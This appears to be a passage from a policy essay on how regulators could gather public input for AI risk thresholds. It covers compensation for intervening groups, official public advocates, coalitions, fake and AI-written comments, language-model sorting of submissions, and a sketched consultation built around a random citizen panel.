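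The main objection to these awards is that groups come to depend on them. By around 2019 they had become the main source of money for many of the groups, according to the law firm Downey Brand's *Court of Appeal Again Rejects CPUC Intervenor Compensation Award to TURN*. The commission judges whether a contribution was substantial, so a group that needs the next award has a reason not to annoy it. An article on the campaign group Consumer Watchdog's website mentions a common complaint that the money goes to groups that avoid opposing utilities' projects outright. Because the award depends on the contribution, a group may also have to fund its own work at first, which shuts out the poorest groups.

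In 1975 Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission the power to pay people's costs of taking part in its rulemaking, including lawyers and expert witnesses. *Funding Public Participation in Agency Proceedings* (1981) says the agency had neither asked for this power nor expected it, and lacked the organisation and experience to use it well. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure, later recommended auditing both how groups spent the money and how good their work was. It also pointed out that Congress hadn't said whether the payments were mainly meant to broaden the sources of information, improve its quality or encourage people to express their views. Those aims can conflict in a consultation on AI thresholds, because the group with the best evidence on biological weapons may not share most people's attitude to risk.

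A levy on AI developers could fund a similar scheme. To limit dependence, a body other than the regulator should decide who gets the money, and it should pay part of each grant in advance.

### An official advocate for the public

A government can also employ people to argue the public's case. In California, the staff of the Office of Ratepayer Advocates represented customers from inside the utilities commission. Such an office has a steady budget and builds up expertise, so it can follow a slow technical dispute that a charity would have to drop. Its effect is hard to measure because, if it intervenes routinely, there are few cases without it to use for comparison.

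Official advocates don't always side with other representatives of the public. When a consumer group, the Utility Consumers' Action Network, asked for payment, the official advocate's office raised concerns about paying for time spent in working groups (CPUC, 1998). The office may have been protecting customers from unnecessary costs, but the group that would have lost the money also represented customers.

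An advocate would find it harder to represent the public on AI thresholds than on electricity prices, because most customers want lower bills but people disagree about how much AI risk to accept. An advocate who always asked for the strictest limit would misrepresent people who would accept more risk to get new medicines sooner. The advocate would need good survey data to know what to argue, so the role would work best alongside a randomly selected panel.

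### Coalitions of unlike groups

Groups can also gain influence by allying with organisations unlike themselves. Maraam Dwidar, a political scientist, studied coalitions' comments on about 350 rules from roughly 90 US agencies between 2005 and 2015. She used plagiarism software to measure how much wording each comment shared with the final rule. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), she said that coalitions of different kinds of organisation, such as a company and a civil liberties group, had significantly more influence than others. Coalitions that crossed party lines, included businesses or had more money had no such advantage.

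Dwidar suggests that a joint comment from dissimilar groups signals credibility to officials who have thousands of comments to read, and that negotiating an agreement improves the proposal. She found similar results, with much larger effects, for coalitions that represented disadvantaged minorities. This is encouraging for small groups, because finding an ally costs less than hiring a law firm.

Still, the coalitions' diversity may not have caused their success. Groups that differ from each other are most likely to agree on modest requests, which agencies grant more readily. Dwidar checked that quotations from the draft rule weren't distorting her results, but her measure, like the one in the Dodd-Frank study, still favours longer comments. Coalitions also did better on rules that few people noticed, and AI thresholds will probably attract more attention.

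A joint comment can also leave out the most important issue. If a developer and a safety group both support clearer incident reports but disagree completely about acceptable risk, their joint comment would ask for the reports and omit the question of risk.

### Meeting logs and reasons for changes

Access to officials can remain unequal even when published logs make private lobbying visible. Industry still dominated the White House meetings long after officials began to log them. If a log gives only names and dates, critics also can't answer the arguments made in the meeting. For AI thresholds, officials could publish a short summary of each meeting with a developer, including any number the developer proposed, before written comments close. The main objection is that developers might then share less about dangerous capabilities. To address this, officials could withhold the sensitive details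 and still publish what the developer asked for.

A duty to explain changes applies after people have commented. US agencies must reply to commenters, and Dwidar says the replies often fill tens or even hundreds of pages, but many come with no change to the rule. Aaronson and Moreno use a scale from the International Association for Public Participation on which a government that consults people also promises to tell them how their views affected the decision. They found no such feedback in the United States, Australia or Colombia. For a threshold, the explanation could be a short table listing each change to a number or definition, who asked for it and why the regulator agreed. The drafters of the EU's code did roughly this for one concession.

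Officials can undermine both measures through timing and language. In the same Niskanen Center interview, the political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter said that agencies write longer and less readable rules when interest groups are watching closely and a court challenge is likely. They also choose when to publish, and how much to consult, according to the opposition they expect. A minimum comment period and a plain-language summary would therefore help small groups more than companies with lawyers on staff.

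### AI-written comments

Language models can now write a competent comment in minutes, which changes the costs in Olson's problem. In the earlier example, a professional comment cost 20,000 and was worth 0.05 to each member of the public. A society with 10,000 members would value the comment at 500, far too little to justify hiring a professional. If a volunteer with a language model could produce something nearly as good for 200, commenting would be worthwhile for the society. It still wouldn't be for an individual, because even ten minutes of someone's time is worth more than 0.05. Small organised groups therefore have the most to gain from honest use of AI, along with people who find official English difficult.

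The same tools make it easier to invent supporters, which was already a problem before ChatGPT. In 2021 New York's attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the US government's 2017 repeal of its net neutrality rules were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million of them, and a college student who opposed the repeal had sent 7.7 million under made-up names. In 2019 another student, Max Weiss, used a language model far weaker than today's to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. These were more than half of all the comments submitted until he withdrew them, and people he tested couldn't tell them from human ones.

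Steven Balla and colleagues reviewed these problems in a 2021 report for the Administrative Conference, which Fan and Yao cite. The Conference then advised agencies to consider software that groups identical comments, and to let people ask for the removal of comments sent falsely in their names. Grouping works less well on AI-written comments, because AI can word each one differently.

The damage fake comments do depends on how officials use them. Mass campaigns seem to have little effect on rules, so ten thousand fake letters may only waste officials' time and bury the useful ones. A consultation that asks for a number is more vulnerable. One dishonest reply has little effect on the median answer, but a majority of dishonest replies can determine it. Checking identities would help, though it would put off people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a developer's staff. Random selection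 avoids most of this problem because only invited people can answer.

### Sorting comments with language models

Agencies also use AI to read the comments they receive. The US health department tried this in a 2024 pilot that kept people in charge of the review. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 1,260 comments about which foods shops must stock in order to accept food stamps. On 150 comments that people had labelled, each model was about 93% to 96% accurate at telling support from opposition. But when asked to name each comment's main argument, one model produced an average of 137 different themes and another 237, and the models' labels rarely matched. Some of the mismatch is only in wording. Still, two agencies with different software could read the same comments and report different concerns to their superiors.

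Giving the models a fixed list of 17 themes made them agree more, but Najera and colleagues argue that this hid the disagreement without resolving it. They also had a person label 40 comments and then revise the labels after seeing the models' answers. The revisions often introduced ideas none of the models had found. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one reader and 40 comments, but it is a good reason to keep people involved. The researchers recommend running several models and sending people the comments the models disagree on.

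In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) tried to make automated sorting easier to check. Their program sorted 4,322 submissions to the European Commission about a planned consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act. For every topic it found, it had to copy an exact quotation, so that an official could click through to the original. When the team compared the 20,951 quotations with the submissions, 99.1% matched. The program could also add topics that weren't on the Commission's list, and it picked up concerns about age checks and about payment companies that block legal purchases.

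A genuine quotation can still have the wrong label, and quotations can't reveal what the program missed. Bertaglia and colleagues leave a systematic test of topic quality to future work. They also warn that the program handles tables and lists of recommendations poorly. It scores each passage in an attached document before the language model sees it:

score = 0.55 × length + 0.45 × share of letters − 0.35 × digit penalty

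Each component runs from 0 to 1, and the program normally skips passages whose total score is below 0.5. Suppose a line in a table proposes a limit of 10^-6 for one harm and 10^-7 for another. If it scores 0.3 for length, 0.6 for letters and 0.4 for digits, its total is 0.295, so the program might never send it to the language model. A filter designed for consumer law could therefore discard the numbers that a consultation on thresholds is meant to collect. The loss should mainly affect long submissions, because the program keeps up to 60 passages from each document regardless of their scores. Anyone reusing the program should change the filter and read a sample of what it skips.

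### A possible threshold consultation

A regulator could combine the design features with the best support. It could ask a randomly selected panel how much risk is acceptable, and use a separate open call for comments to gather evidence about models, tests and costs.

| Stage | What happens | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Groups with opposing views check the briefing materials and the wording of the questions | They may all overlook the same option |
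| Survey | A random sample of 1,500 people states how much risk it would accept, for several harms and benefits | Many people won't reply |
| Deliberation | 300 of them discuss the questions over four paid days, then answer again; the rest serve as a control group | Experts may sway the panel |
| Evidence | Anyone can comment, small groups can apply for grants, and officials publish summaries of their meetings with developers | Developers still know most about their models |
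| Decision | The regulator sets the threshold and explains each change, including any departure from the panel's answers | It can give reasons and still ignore the panel |

A panel of 300 people would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, small enough to show whether a limit has broad support. The regulator could then use the nuclear industry's two-limit system. It might forbid models above the level of risk that only 10% of the panel would accept, allow those below the level that 90% would accept, and require further safeguards for those in between. The choice of 10% and 90% is also a value judgement, so the panel should discuss it too.

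Paying participants $200 a day would cost $240,000. Facilitators, experts, translators and grants for small groups could easily multiply that. The process would probably take most of a year, during which developers would release new models. That delay would matter less than it does for a compute threshold, because people's views on acceptable risk are unlikely to change as fast as the models. Once the regulator had a limit, experts could keep revising the list of capabilities that would exceed it without reconvening the panel.

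Even if everything went well, experts might be unable to estimate a model's risk accurately enough to compare it with the panel's limit. The regulator would then have to decide how much doubt to tolerate. A national panel can also represent only its own country, but a pandemic caused by a model it was willing to accept could harm people everywhere.
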